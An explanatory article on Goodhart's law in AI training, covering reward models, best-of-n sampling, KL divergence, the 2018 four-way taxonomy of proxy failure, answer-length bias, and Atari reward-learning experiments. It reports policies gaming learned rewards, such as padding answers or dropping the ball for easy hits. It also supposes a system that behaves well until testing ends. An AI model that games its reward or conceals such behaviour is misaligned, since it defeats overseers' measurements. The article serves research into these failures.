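# Goodhart's law in AI: from the 2018 taxonomy to measured scaling laws of reward-model overoptimization

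## Reward models and the measurement of optimization

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. The law matters in artificial intelligence because training a system usually means choosing a number and increasing it. When that number is only a proxy for what the designer wants, the system can improve for a while by the designer's standard and then get worse, while the number keeps rising.

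Measuring this effect requires a score on the proxy, a score on the real objective, and a measure of how much optimization has been applied. For language models, the tools for all three come from training on human preferences.

### From human comparisons to a score

The true objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. A proxy is a measurable stand-in that the system optimizes instead. In a 2022 post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law, OpenAI gave the helpfulness of a response and the factual accuracy of a claim as examples of true objectives for its language models. A person must check the text carefully to judge either one, and training requires far more judgments than people can supply. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgments and train a second model, called the reward model, to predict the rest. The reward model's score serves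 as the proxy.

The judgments are usually comparisons, in which a labeler reads a prompt and two outputs and picks the better one. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected almost 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. On a subset of them, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Even a careful comparison is therefore a noisy measure of quality, and the method for turning comparisons into scores has to allow for that noise.

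The standard method is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assigns each output a score r and makes the probability of a judge's choice depend on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Equal scores give a probability of one half. As the gap widens, the probability approaches 1 but never reaches it, which allows for disagreement among labelers.

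To build a reward model, developers typically take a language model and add a small layer that outputs a single number for a whole prompt and response. For each comparison in the data they compute the logistic loss,

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

and adjust the model's parameters to bring the average loss down. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows, this amounts to maximum likelihood: the best parameters are the ones that make the labelers' actual choices most probable.

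Suppose the reward model gives output A a score of 1.5 and output B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeler will pick A 73% of the time. If the labeler picks A, the loss is 0.31. If the labeler picks B, the loss is 1.31 and the gradient with respect to the score difference is almost three times as large, so training adjusts the scores more when the model ranks the pair wrongly.

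Only differences between a reward model's scores matter. When one output scores 2 points higher than another, the model predicts an 88% chance that a labeler will choose the higher-scoring output. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same prediction as any other pair one point apart, so the zero point is arbitrary and researchers set it by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

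Such a score probably contains errors. Stiennon and colleagues noted that their reward model had limited capacity and learned from a small amount of data covering a fairly narrow range of summaries. The labels themselves can also differ from what people really want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that labelers sometimes choose options that only appear to match their intent. Experiments on reward models mostly set this second problem aside. They treat the judge's verdict as the truth and measure how well the reward model tracks it under optimization pressure.

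### Two ways of optimizing a policy

The policy is the model being optimized. Given a prompt x, it defines a probability distribution π(y|x) over possible outputs y. Optimization starts from an initial policy π₀, usually a language model already trained on examples of good answers, and produces a policy π whose outputs score higher on the reward model.

Reinforcement learning raises the reward model's scores by changing the policy, the model that produces the outputs. The policy produces outputs for a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The next batch comes from the adjusted policy, so the changes accumulate. The usual algorithm in this literature is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which restrains how much the policy changes in one update.

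Developers often add a penalty for straying from the starting point. Stiennon and colleagues used a reward of this form, where λ sets the strength of the penalty:

r(x, y) − λ log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

An output loses reward if the new policy is much more likely to produce it than the initial policy was. This penalty makes the policy less likely to collapse onto a single kind of answer and keeps its outputs close to the kind the reward model was trained on.

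The other method, best-of-n sampling, leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The initial policy produces n outputs for the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one is used as the answer. Every answer therefore takes n attempts at the time of use. The method is crude but works surprisingly well. With WebGPT, an OpenAI model that browses the web to answer questions, best-of-64 outperformed the version trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI suggested this may be partly because 64 attempts could visit many more websites. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) still describes the method as widely used.

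Best-of-n is also convenient for researchers. Only the ranking of the n outputs matters, so stretching or squeezing the reward scale doesn't affect which one is chosen, and researchers can work out the procedure's effect on the policy by hand.

### KL divergence as a measure of distance

Counting training steps cannot put the two methods on one axis, because best-of-n has no training steps. The common yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far the optimized policy has moved from the initial one:

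KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ], with y drawn from π

To estimate the KL divergence, researchers sample many outputs from the optimized policy across many prompts. For each output, they divide its probability under the optimized policy by its probability under the initial policy and take the natural logarithm. The average of these logarithms is the estimate, in nats. The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical.

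A simple example from the OpenAI post illustrates the scale of KL divergence. A policy samples from the initial policy until an output lands in some favored set, then returns that output. If the set has probability p under the initial policy, the new policy's KL divergence from the initial one is −log p. That is 4.6 nats when p is 1 in 100, and 10 nats when p is about 1 in 22,000.

Best-of-n does something close to this, and its KL divergence has a formula, which Stiennon and colleagues already gave in a footnote in 2020:

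KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The derivation is short. Give every output a position u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the initial policy's outputs that score below it on the proxy. One draw from the initial policy is equally likely to land anywhere in that interval, so its density is 1 throughout. Best-of-n keeps the largest of n such draws. All n land below u with probability uⁿ, which gives the winner a density of n·uⁿ⁻¹. Since the initial density is 1, this is also the ratio of new probability to old, and the KL divergence is the average of its logarithm over winners:

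KL = E[log(n·uⁿ⁻¹)] = log n + (n − 1)·E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step uses the fact that log u averages −1/n when u is the largest of n uniform draws. For large n, the result is almost one nat below log n because the best of n samples falls outside the top 1/n of the distribution about 37% of the time. Sampling only from the top 1/n would give log n.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) pairs this formula with a second one, which gives the probability that the best of n samples outscores a fresh draw from the initial policy. That probability is n/(n + 1), since the fresh draw has a one in n + 1 chance of being the best of all n + 1 samples.

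| n | KL divergence (nats) | Chance that the winner outscores a fresh draw on the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% |

Best-of-n sampling increases KL divergence very slowly. Once n is large, each doubling of the number of samples adds about 0.7 nats, and going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 adds only 4.1. Reaching 20 nats would take more than a billion samples per answer. Reinforcement learning does not have this limit. In settings such as summarization, OpenAI typically used it to reach around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

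The formula log n − (n − 1)/n assumes that the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence but can be badly wrong as an estimate. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most make the better output certain, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For 60,000 samples, this bound is small only if every output is much rarer than one in seven billion. A paragraph of free text should easily meet that condition, but a yes-or-no answer would not. Gui and colleagues likewise conclude that for language models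 the actual KL divergence is almost equal to the formula.

A more serious limitation of KL divergence as a measure of optimization is that it reflects the size of a change but not its direction. A policy could pick up a harmless verbal habit that adds many nats of KL without affecting either score, while a small, well-aimed change could alter its behavior a great deal and add very little KL. Stiennon and colleagues found that when best-of-n and PPO policies had the same average reward, human judges considered them similar in quality, even though the PPO policy had moved farther from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between methods. It still works well as the horizontal axis when plotting results for a single method.

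### One pool of samples for every n

The vertical axis is the true score. The obvious way to estimate it for best-of-n is to run the procedure many times and average the winners' true scores. With n = 64, each run uses 64 outputs to produce a single number, and the experimenter has to start again for n = 32.

An appendix to *WebGPT* (2021) contains a more economical estimator. Draw one pool of N outputs for a prompt and sort them by proxy score, from rank 1 (lowest) to rank N (highest). Then consider every possible subset of size n. The output at rank i wins a subset only when the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 outputs below it. Counting those subsets gives its weight:

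weight of rank i = C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the weight is zero for ranks below n. The weighted sum of true scores is an unbiased estimate of the expected true score of best-of-n, and the same pool can be used for every n from 1 to N.

Suppose a pool of four outputs has true scores of 0, 1, 3 and 2, listed in order of rising proxy score. The proxy has the order mostly right but ranks the second-best output first. For n = 1, every output has weight 1/4 and the best-of-n estimate of the true score is 1.5. For n = 2, the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, which gives 2.17. For n = 3, the estimate is 2.25. For n = 4, the top-ranked output is always selected, and the estimate drops to 2.

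However, the pool can require more true scores than running best-of-n directly, which needs one only for each winner. The pool needs one for every output that carries weight, and at n = 1 that means all of them. These scores are easy to get if they come from a program or a model. If they come from people, a pool of 1,000 answers to each of 100 questions requires 100,000 judgments. An experimenter could have people score only part of the pool, but the curve would be noisier.

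*WebGPT* used a second reward model, trained on a separate portion of the data, in place of human evaluators. The second model's scores predicted human preference well up to n = 64. The paper warns that they would probably become too optimistic for large enough n, because selection would eventually exploit the second model's errors too. Gao and colleagues went further in their 2022 experiment by treating a large fixed reward model's scores as the ground truth.

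### Overoptimization and shortfall

The pool of four outputs already shows a pattern that recurs throughout this subject. As n grows, the winner's average proxy score can only rise, while its true score rises at first and then falls. Stiennon and colleagues saw this with human judges. Light optimization against their reward model improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were the opposite of the labelers' preferences. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, a theoretical study of methods that select among outputs, starts from the observation that naively scaling up the sampling in best-of-n can also degrade performance.

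Overoptimization means optimizing a proxy past the point where the true score starts to fall. In a shortfall, by contrast, the true score keeps rising, but by less than the proxy predicted. Some shortfall is almost unavoidable, because the output with the highest proxy score tends to be one whose score is an overestimate.

The true score can lag behind the proxy indefinitely without falling. Suppose the proxy equals the true score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. An output that scores 2 points above average on the proxy then has an expected true score 1 point above average. At 4 points on the proxy, the expected true gain is 2. On average, half of the proxy gain is noise, but stronger selection still raises the expected true score. Gao and colleagues use this model to argue that a falling true score requires another explanation, either noise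 of a different shape or another of the four kinds of failure in the 2018 taxonomy. They also treat the gap between proxy and true score as a sign of how far the policy has exploited the reward model. This is reasonable, but a wide gap does not show that the true score has started to fall.

When the true score is still rising but by less than the proxy predicts, a developer should expect smaller gains and continue optimizing, whereas past the peak, further optimization lowers the true score. The proxy score rises in both cases, so distinguishing them requires true scores measured at several distances from the initial policy. These measurements must be precise because the true-score curve is nearly flat around its peak, and a handful of noisy human comparisons can easily miss the start of the decline.

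## The four kinds of proxy failure described in 2017 and 2018

Several mechanisms can make a proxy overstate the true score, but only some of them can make the true score fall. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, distinguished four of them in his post "Goodhart Taxonomy" on December 30, 2017. David Manheim then helped him turn the post into a paper. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2018), restates the four definitions, using V for the true objective and U for the proxy.

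*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) adds a regulator who cannot observe the goal V and so permits only states of the world whose proxy score reaches a threshold c. Raising c applies more selection pressure. The paper defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimization, in the statistical relationship between the goal and its proxy.

### Regressional: selecting the noise

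In the regressional kind, the proxy U equals the true goal V plus noise, so selecting for a high U also selects for positive noise, and V falls short of U. Garrabrant's example is height in basketball. Height helps a player, but the best player when he wrote was only 6'3", and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably be worse.

When V and the noise are independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1, half of the proxy gain is noise. If an option has a proxy score of 3, V and the noise have the same expected value given that score, because they have the same distribution and the score is their sum. The two expected values must add up to 3, so the expected true value is 1.5. For normal variables with unequal variances, Gao and colleagues give a formula that divides the proxy's excess over its average in proportion to the variances. If the noise has three times the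 variance of V, a proxy score of 3 implies an expected true value of 0.75.

The regulator's threshold gives a similar result. With equal variances and c = 3, about 1.7% of options pass, and their true values average 1.75. Selecting the top 1.7% by V itself would give an average of 2.48. The options the proxy admits are therefore worse than those chosen by V, but still far better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect the most fundamental of the four, because any inexact measure produces it.

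The 2018 paper offers few remedies. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, suggests one for each of the first three kinds of failure. For regressional Goodhart, it suggests replacing the raw score with a Bayes estimate, the expected value of V given the score. In the example above, that means halving every score. The designer is no longer disappointed on average, but still picks the same option because the ranking is unchanged.

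Sometimes a Bayes estimate does improve the choice. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, the true value V has variance 1, and the proxy equals V plus or minus 10, with even odds. A score of 11 then almost certainly means a true value of 1, and a score of −8 almost certainly means a true value of 2, so choosing by the Bayes estimate selects the better option despite its much lower score. But this requires knowing the distribution of the noise. Exact Bayesian estimates also often take too much computation, and they are reliable only if the prior includes the true situation.

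The ±10 example also shows that when a proxy is the goal plus independent noise, the true value may not rise steadily with the proxy, depending on the shape of the noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak effect when the error is normal. But when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, it finds that the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores. Huge errors are then more common than hugely good options, so an extreme score usually belongs to an ordinary option with an enormous error.

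Even so, under the threshold rule, independent noise cannot make the average true value V of the options that pass lower than that of the whole population. This is because a higher V always makes an option at least as likely to pass, whatever the noise distribution. The average can rise and then fall back towards its starting value, but independent noise cannot explain a policy that ends up worse than it began.

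### Extremal: leaving the familiar range

Extremal Goodhart occurs when very high proxy values arise in conditions unlike those where people observed the proxy's correlation with the goal. In Garrabrant's example, height predicts basketball ability among ordinary people, but the prediction fails for Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11". A pituitary disorder caused his height, and he needed leg braces to walk.

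Manheim and Garrabrant divide this kind in two. In "model insufficiency", the proxy is a simplification that works well in the range where people have data, but selection moves outside that range. For example, a straight line may closely fit a short stretch of a curve where the higher-order terms are small, but it fits poorly where those terms are large. In a "change in regime", the relationship itself differs beyond some boundary. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds faster than it was designed for, so the rule connecting its readings to storm damage stops holding, even if it was exactly right for lighter winds. More data from the familiar range could help with a poor fit, but would not reveal a boundary outside that range.

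Garrabrant explains in a later question to other researchers, *How does gradient descent interact with Goodhart*, that he often pictures optimization as drawing n points and keeping the one with the largest U, which is best-of-n sampling. Combined with a change in regime, this procedure makes the true value rise and then fall.

Suppose proxy scores follow a standard normal distribution, and the true value equals the proxy score up to a score of 3. Above 3, the true value is 6 points lower than the proxy score. Only about one option in 740 scores above 3, so the correlation between proxy and true value across the whole population is still 0.98. The following results come from taking the highest-scoring of k options.

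| Options sampled (k) | Winner's average proxy score | Chance the winner lies past the boundary | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.1% | −0.01 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.3% | 1.46 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 6.5% | 1.86 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.6% | 1.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 74% | −1.20 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | over 99.9% | −2.15 |

More sampling helps until k is about 50. After that, the growing chance of crossing the boundary outweighs the benefit of higher scores, and by k = 1,000 the winner is worse on average than an option picked at random. Garrabrant's remark that extremely large U values can coincide with small V values without breaking the overall correlation describes this pattern. These extreme cases are too rare to affect the correlation, but a strong optimizer selects them.

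Demski and Garrabrant discuss a remedy called quantilization, which optimizes a proxy only moderately. The designer begins with a trusted distribution of options on which the proxy's average error is below a known amount c (a different quantity from the regulator's threshold). A quantilizer then picks at random from the top fraction f of that distribution, ranked by proxy score. Even if all the error falls in that fraction, the expected overestimate is at most c/f.

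In the example above, the average error is 6 × 0.00135, or about 0.008. The expected overestimate is therefore at most 0.4 points when picking at random from the top 2%, and at most 4 points when picking from the top 0.2%. Keeping the top fraction f gives a KL divergence of −log f nats from the trusted distribution, so the bound equals c·e^KL and grows by a factor of about 2.7 with each additional nat.

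Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that they do not know where the method's trusted distribution should come from or how to estimate c. They also worry that a designer who lowers f will see performance improve, perhaps up to a sudden failure.

### Causal: acting on something that does not cause the goal

Regressional and extremal Goodhart need only selection among existing options, while causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene. The proxy U and the goal V may be correlated because V causes U or because a third factor causes both. Raising U directly then leaves V unchanged. In Garrabrant's example, someone who wants to be taller notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball, which does not make them taller.

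Manheim and Garrabrant subdivide this kind by the point of intervention, and a school can illustrate each case:

- **Shared cause.** Two tests correlate partly because some students are good at taking tests. A teacher who trains every student in test-taking removes that source of variation, so one test becomes a poorer guide to the other.
- **Intermediary.** Knowledge affects a student's answers, and the answers determine the grade. A teacher who hands out the answers raises grades and breaks their link to knowledge.
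- **Metric manipulation.** The teacher changes the grades directly.

Causal Goodhart can occur even when the regulator's model is accurate. A planner with a perfect model of wind speeds can make it wrong by building so many windmills that they slow the wind. A mistaken belief about causes, however, does not by itself produce causal Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant consider several of these mistakes, including overlooking a factor that affects both proxy and goal, and conclude that if the regulator only selects and does not intervene, the result is a worse case of regressional or extremal Goodhart.

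In *What does optimization mean again*, Manheim later used a cup of water to distinguish extremal from causal failures. The aim is to get the water level near the top. Overfilling the cup until it spills is an extremal failure, while moving it to catch more water and breaking it against a wall is a causal one. Breaking the cup takes very little optimization, so a mild intervention can fail completely if it disturbs the wrong part of the system.

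To avoid causal Goodhart, a decision-maker must correctly predict what would happen under each possible action (the counterfactuals). Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a person who carries an umbrella to make it rain. Umbrellas and rain go together in observational data. To learn that the umbrella has no effect, the person would have to know the causal structure or run a trial in which someone carries an umbrella on randomly chosen days.

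### Adversarial: another agent exploits the proxy

In adversarial proxy failure, a second agent with a different goal learns which proxy the regulator uses and makes high proxy scores serve its own goal. Garrabrant's simplest example is an aspiring professional basketball player who lies about their height.

Manheim and Garrabrant present a subtler version in which the agent never changes the regulator's metric. The regulator selects on a metric equal to its own goal plus an error X. Before the regulator chooses, the agent selects on the product of X and the agent's own goal. Suppose there are four equally likely states, one for each combination of X = +1 or −1 and a value to the agent of +1 or −1. The agent removes the two states where the product is negative, which leaves one state where both numbers are +1 and one where both are −1. The regulator then picks a state with a high metric value,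 which favors X = +1, and so picks the state the agent wanted. Without the agent's selection, the regulator's choice would have been worth zero to the agent on average.

The 2018 paper names this pattern after Campbell's law, the social scientist Donald Campbell's observation that using an indicator to make decisions encourages people to corrupt it. The paper also adds a second group of cases, in which the regulator creates the problem by paying for the metric. The standard example, possibly a legend, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India. People bred cobras to collect the money, and the country ended up with more snakes. The breeders had no prior conflict with the government's goal, but the bounty gave them a reason to raise the count of dead cobras in a way the government had not considered.

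This kind of failure comes with no formula for a remedy. Institutions can make gaming harder by keeping a measure secret or choosing it only after people have acted, but those precautions depend on the adversary being separate from the optimizer. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a large enough space of possible systems is bound to include some that follow adversarial strategies, so a developer searching that space could find an adversary that nobody put there. Such a system would be hard to detect in advance because it would have reason to behave well until testing was over.

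### Answer length as a test case

Answer length is a useful test of the categories because it is a well-documented proxy for quality. Singhal (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied reinforcement learning from human preferences in three settings and found that longer outputs accounted for most of the improvement in reward. A reward based only on length reproduced most of the downstream gains over the initial models. Singhal traced the bias mainly to the reward models, which had learned it from preference data. According to *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), the people who label this data may unconsciously associate length with quality or completeness.

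Answer length can be a regressional proxy for thoroughness. If thorough answers are usually longer, length reflects both thoroughness and an unrelated tendency to ramble, so the longest answer in a batch will tend to be high on both.

Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate two of the other kinds, extremal and causal. In the extremal example, longer answers are always better within the training data. The reward model extrapolates this to all lengths, but the pattern fails at some length outside the data. In the causal example, informativeness makes answers both longer and better. The reward model learns to reward length, and the policy produces longer answers that are no more informative.

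A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how a reward model can learn to reward an answer's length even when human preference depends only on the quality of its content. A hidden variable, user engagement, raises both content quality and length. The reward model receives the exact length but only a noisy measure of content quality. Length therefore provides extra information about content quality, and the fitted model gives it a positive weight.

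A numerical example shows the difference between selecting and intervening. Suppose content and length each equal engagement plus an independent random term, and the content measure equals content plus a further independent error. Engagement, the random terms and the error each have variance 1, and preference is twice the content. The best linear prediction of preference then gives the content measure a weight of 1.2 and length a weight of 0.4. Among naturally written answers, each extra unit of length goes with half a unit more content on average, so choosing longer answers helps. Padding an answer by ten units adds 4 points of reward but no content.

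To correct for length, the simulation removes whatever length can predict from both the preference and the content measure, then fits the reward on what remains. Over 100 repetitions, this gave length a weight of about zero. The method works there because the simulation's designers knew that length had no causal effect. In real answers, extra length sometimes adds information, so removing all credit for it could penalize complete answers.

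Experiments could separate the three readings. A researcher could compare naturally long answers with naturally short ones, compare the short ones with padded versions that add no content, and then repeat both comparisons at lengths beyond those in the training data. If padding raises the reward model's score at ordinary lengths, that points to a causal failure. If longer answers are better at ordinary lengths but not beyond them, the failure is extremal. A policy's answers could keep getting longer under either failure.

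Long answers would count as an adversarial failure only if the policy had a goal of its own and padded its answers to serve that goal. Gao and colleagues did not expect this because they considered their models too weak for such strategies.

### Disputes about the categories

The boundaries are just as uncertain outside machine learning. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* applies the four kinds to a person who treats agreement as a sign of good reasoning. One difficult case is a manager who notices that people agree more readily with someone in power. The case looks adversarial if subordinates flatter the manager on purpose, but more like noise or a mistaken cause if the manager simply discovers that acting with authority produces agreement. The author classified it first as adversarial, then causal, then regressional, and finally adversarial again. The author also separates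 regressional from extremal cases by whether they fall within the normal range of experience, but acknowledges that this line depends on the observer.

Some critics argued that the regressional kind is not Goodhart's law at all, because the law describes a regularity that collapses under pressure, while in the normal model the expected true value keeps rising with the proxy at a constant rate. *Constructing Goodhart* argues similarly that noise alone produces no Goodhart effect without much stronger assumptions. The 2018 paper's own definition strengthens this objection. A partial answer is that the correlation between proxy and true value does weaken under selection. In the equal-variance example, it is 0.71 across all options but only 0.31 among those with proxy scores of 3 or more. The proxy is therefore worse at ranking the high-scoring options, though choosing the highest score is still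 the best policy.

*Constructing Goodhart* offers trade-offs as a better explanation. In an old story about Soviet planning, factories judged by the number of nails they made produced huge quantities of tiny, useless ones. If a factory's nails are far too big, making them smaller improves both their number and their usefulness. A competent factory has already made every change that improves both, so it can raise the count only by making the nails smaller or weaker than they should be. A reader gives a geometric example in the comments. The goal is to maximize x + y, the proxy is x, and the point (x, y) must stay within a circle of radius 1 centered on the origin. As the point moves along the edge from (0, 1) to (1, 0), x keeps rising, but x + y climbs from 1 to about 1.41 and then falls back to 1.

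That decline depends on where the search begins. For points drawn at random from inside the circle, y averages zero at every value of x, so picking the point with the highest x never lowers the expected total. With the same goal and proxy, the total can therefore rise and then fall for an optimizer that starts from a good solution, but rise steadily for one that samples at random. None of the four definitions mentions the starting point. Gao and colleagues place proxies that leave out relevant features near the extremal kind. This is reasonable, though in the circle the only change in the relationship between proxy and goal is that x eventually can't increase without lowering y.

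One complaint about the adversarial category is that it is too broad to be useful, since a lying job applicant and a badly designed bonus scheme have little in common. Manheim replied that the paper had already described this category as less clear than the others and in need of more work. In later work on groups of agents, he argues that their failures are all versions of single-agent failures, caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination. That is a good reason to study these failures but gives little reason to put them in their own category, because "adversarial" then identifies who causes a failure, while the other three categories describe how it happens.

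Another criticism is that nobody can show the four kinds are exclusive or complete, because the taxonomy defines some statistically and one in terms of agents. The critic who raised it later decided that a better scheme may not be realistic.

In August 2019, the AI safety researchers Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar tried to match the four kinds to an existing classification of safety problems. They treated errors in the choice of objective as regressional or extremal, and they treated tampering, in which a system alters its own reward signal or the data behind it, as causal. They could not match adversarial Goodhart to a single category, because an adversary can exploit any gap between what designers want and what they specify.

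### What the taxonomy did not measure

The taxonomy described plausible mechanisms, and its extremal kind implied that optimizing a proxy could help at first and later do harm. According to Demski and Garrabrant, as optimization increases, the effects tend to appear in a rough order of regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. They warn that a designer who has dealt with the early kinds should not assume the later ones are under control. Testing these claims requires a scale for the amount of optimization, which neither the post nor the paper provides.

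Garrabrant sometimes called sampling 2ⁿ points "n bits of optimization", but in *How does gradient descent interact with Goodhart* he doubted that this describes most real optimizers, which improve a solution step by step. He proposed comparing random sampling with local search at the same proxy score, and two participants at a workshop he attended ran a version of this experiment. They used a small neural network as the true objective and trained a second network on 50 of its values to serve as the proxy. Then they drew a million random points and improved each one with 50 steps of gradient ascent on the proxy.

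At the same proxy score, the improved points had lower true values than the random ones. When the researchers instead trained the proxy to match the slopes of the true objective, the improved points had the higher true values. These were tiny networks, so the direction of the effect is weak evidence about language models. But the experiment shows that a proxy score alone does not determine how much true value an optimizer loses in reaching it.

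Manheim had a related concern about the entropy-based measure of optimization that MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2008, which scores an optimizer by how high it can reach in a ranking of all possible states. *What does optimization mean again* explains that gradient descent never ranks all the states. It searches one region closely and may miss a much better one elsewhere, so its power is hard to compare with that of a broad but coarse search.

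The location of the peak was also undetermined. In the sampling example, moving the boundary from a score of 3 to a score of 4 raises the best number of samples from about 50 to about 1,500. A designer with 100 ordinary observations would probably have no warning of either boundary, because 87% of such datasets contain nothing past a score of 3. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) concludes that for general-purpose AI nobody can locate the breakpoint in advance, and that developers therefore need a principled limit on optimization. That conclusion applies to prediction from first principles and leaves open whether a developer could measure the peak in one system and extrapolate to another. The size of the drop in the example was also arbitrary, and the 2018 models don't determine how steeply a real curve should fall.

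The definitions alone don't identify which kind of failure is present in a given set of data. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies of language-model evaluation and safety, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat the four categories as possible analogies and refuse to diagnose a failure from its symptoms. They ask for direct evidence of the mechanism, such as results from an intervention or from testing outside the familiar range. A curve that rises and then falls could come from a change in regime, heavy-tailed noise or a trade-off with something the proxy leaves out. Gao and colleagues attributed the decline in their own curves mainly to the extremal kind, but the shape of the curves alone could not establish this.

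## Atari and toy experiments with a known true reward

To choose between these explanations, researchers need experiments where they can look up the true score. Video games and robot simulators allow this because a program computes the score at every step. Researchers can hide that score from the policy, train the policy on a proxy, and compare the proxy score with the true score during training. This doesn't require a large language model, and researchers were doing it by 2017.

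### Labels from a program and labels from people

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a policy could learn a task from comparisons alone. The policy played an Atari game or moved a simulated robot. A judge watched two clips of its behavior, each one to two seconds long, and picked the one in which better things happened. The reward model, a small neural network, gave each moment a reward, and the Bradley-Terry formula turned the two clips' total rewards into the probability that the judge would prefer one to the other. The policy trained on these rewards while new comparisons came in, so the reward model kept training on the policy's newest behavior.

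In some runs, contractors compared the clips, typically taking three to five seconds per comparison. In other runs, a program called a synthetic oracle compared them using the hidden reward. It chose the clip with more reward and reported a tie when the two were equal.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" compared 700 human labels with 350, 700 and 1,400 labels from an oracle that judged behavior by the true reward, on eight simulated robotics tasks. With 700 labels, the policies nearly matched ones trained directly on the true reward. Depending on the task, human labels ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient. With 1,400 oracle labels, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the reward model also gave credit for behavior that usually comes just before a reward.

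For seven Atari games, contractors supplied 5,500 labels per game. On most games, their labels worked as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of oracle labels, and often about as well as 3,300 oracle labels. The comparison is rough because each human result comes from a single run, while the oracle results average three runs in Atari and five in robotics.

People sometimes rewarded something different from the game score. In the driving game Enduro, a policy earns points by passing other cars, which it rarely does through random exploration. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing, and the policy trained on their labels beat the one trained on the true score. Such differences can also do harm. Oracle labels rule them out, so if the policy's true score falls in an experiment with oracle labels, the cause must be the reward model or the training of the policy.

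The paper also contains an early case of a policy exploiting a learned reward. In one variant, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, a tennis-like game, the resulting policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept up the same volley indefinitely. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips, and the policy maximized that part.

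### The frozen-reward test

In November 2018, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues deliberately tested that observation in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their system learned to play nine Atari games. The policy first imitated recordings of an expert player, then improved by training on a reward model. The reward model was a convolutional network, a standard design for images, with four convolutional layers and one layer of 64 units, which implies a few hundred thousand parameters at most. The researchers blacked out the on-screen score so that neither the policy nor the reward model could use it.

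Each label compared two 25-step clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. The full schedule had 6,800 labels, with 500 collected before training and the rest at a falling rate over 50 million steps of play. Other schedules had 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 labels. The clips labeled in the full schedule covered at most 340,000 steps, less than 1% of the policy's experience. An oracle provided the labels in most experiments, and contractors provided them in a few.

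With the true score, the researchers could trace bad results to their causes. Between 5% and 10% of the human labels were wrong, which mattered little in most games but did serious damage in Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game with rare rewards. Other failures came from the labelers' preferences. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes gained by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart.

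For the frozen-reward test, the researchers took the reward model from the best full-schedule run in each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new policy against it from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better in any game than a policy trained alongside its reward model, even though having a fully trained reward model from the first step should have made learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The plots for these three games show the predicted reward rising during training while the game score collapses.

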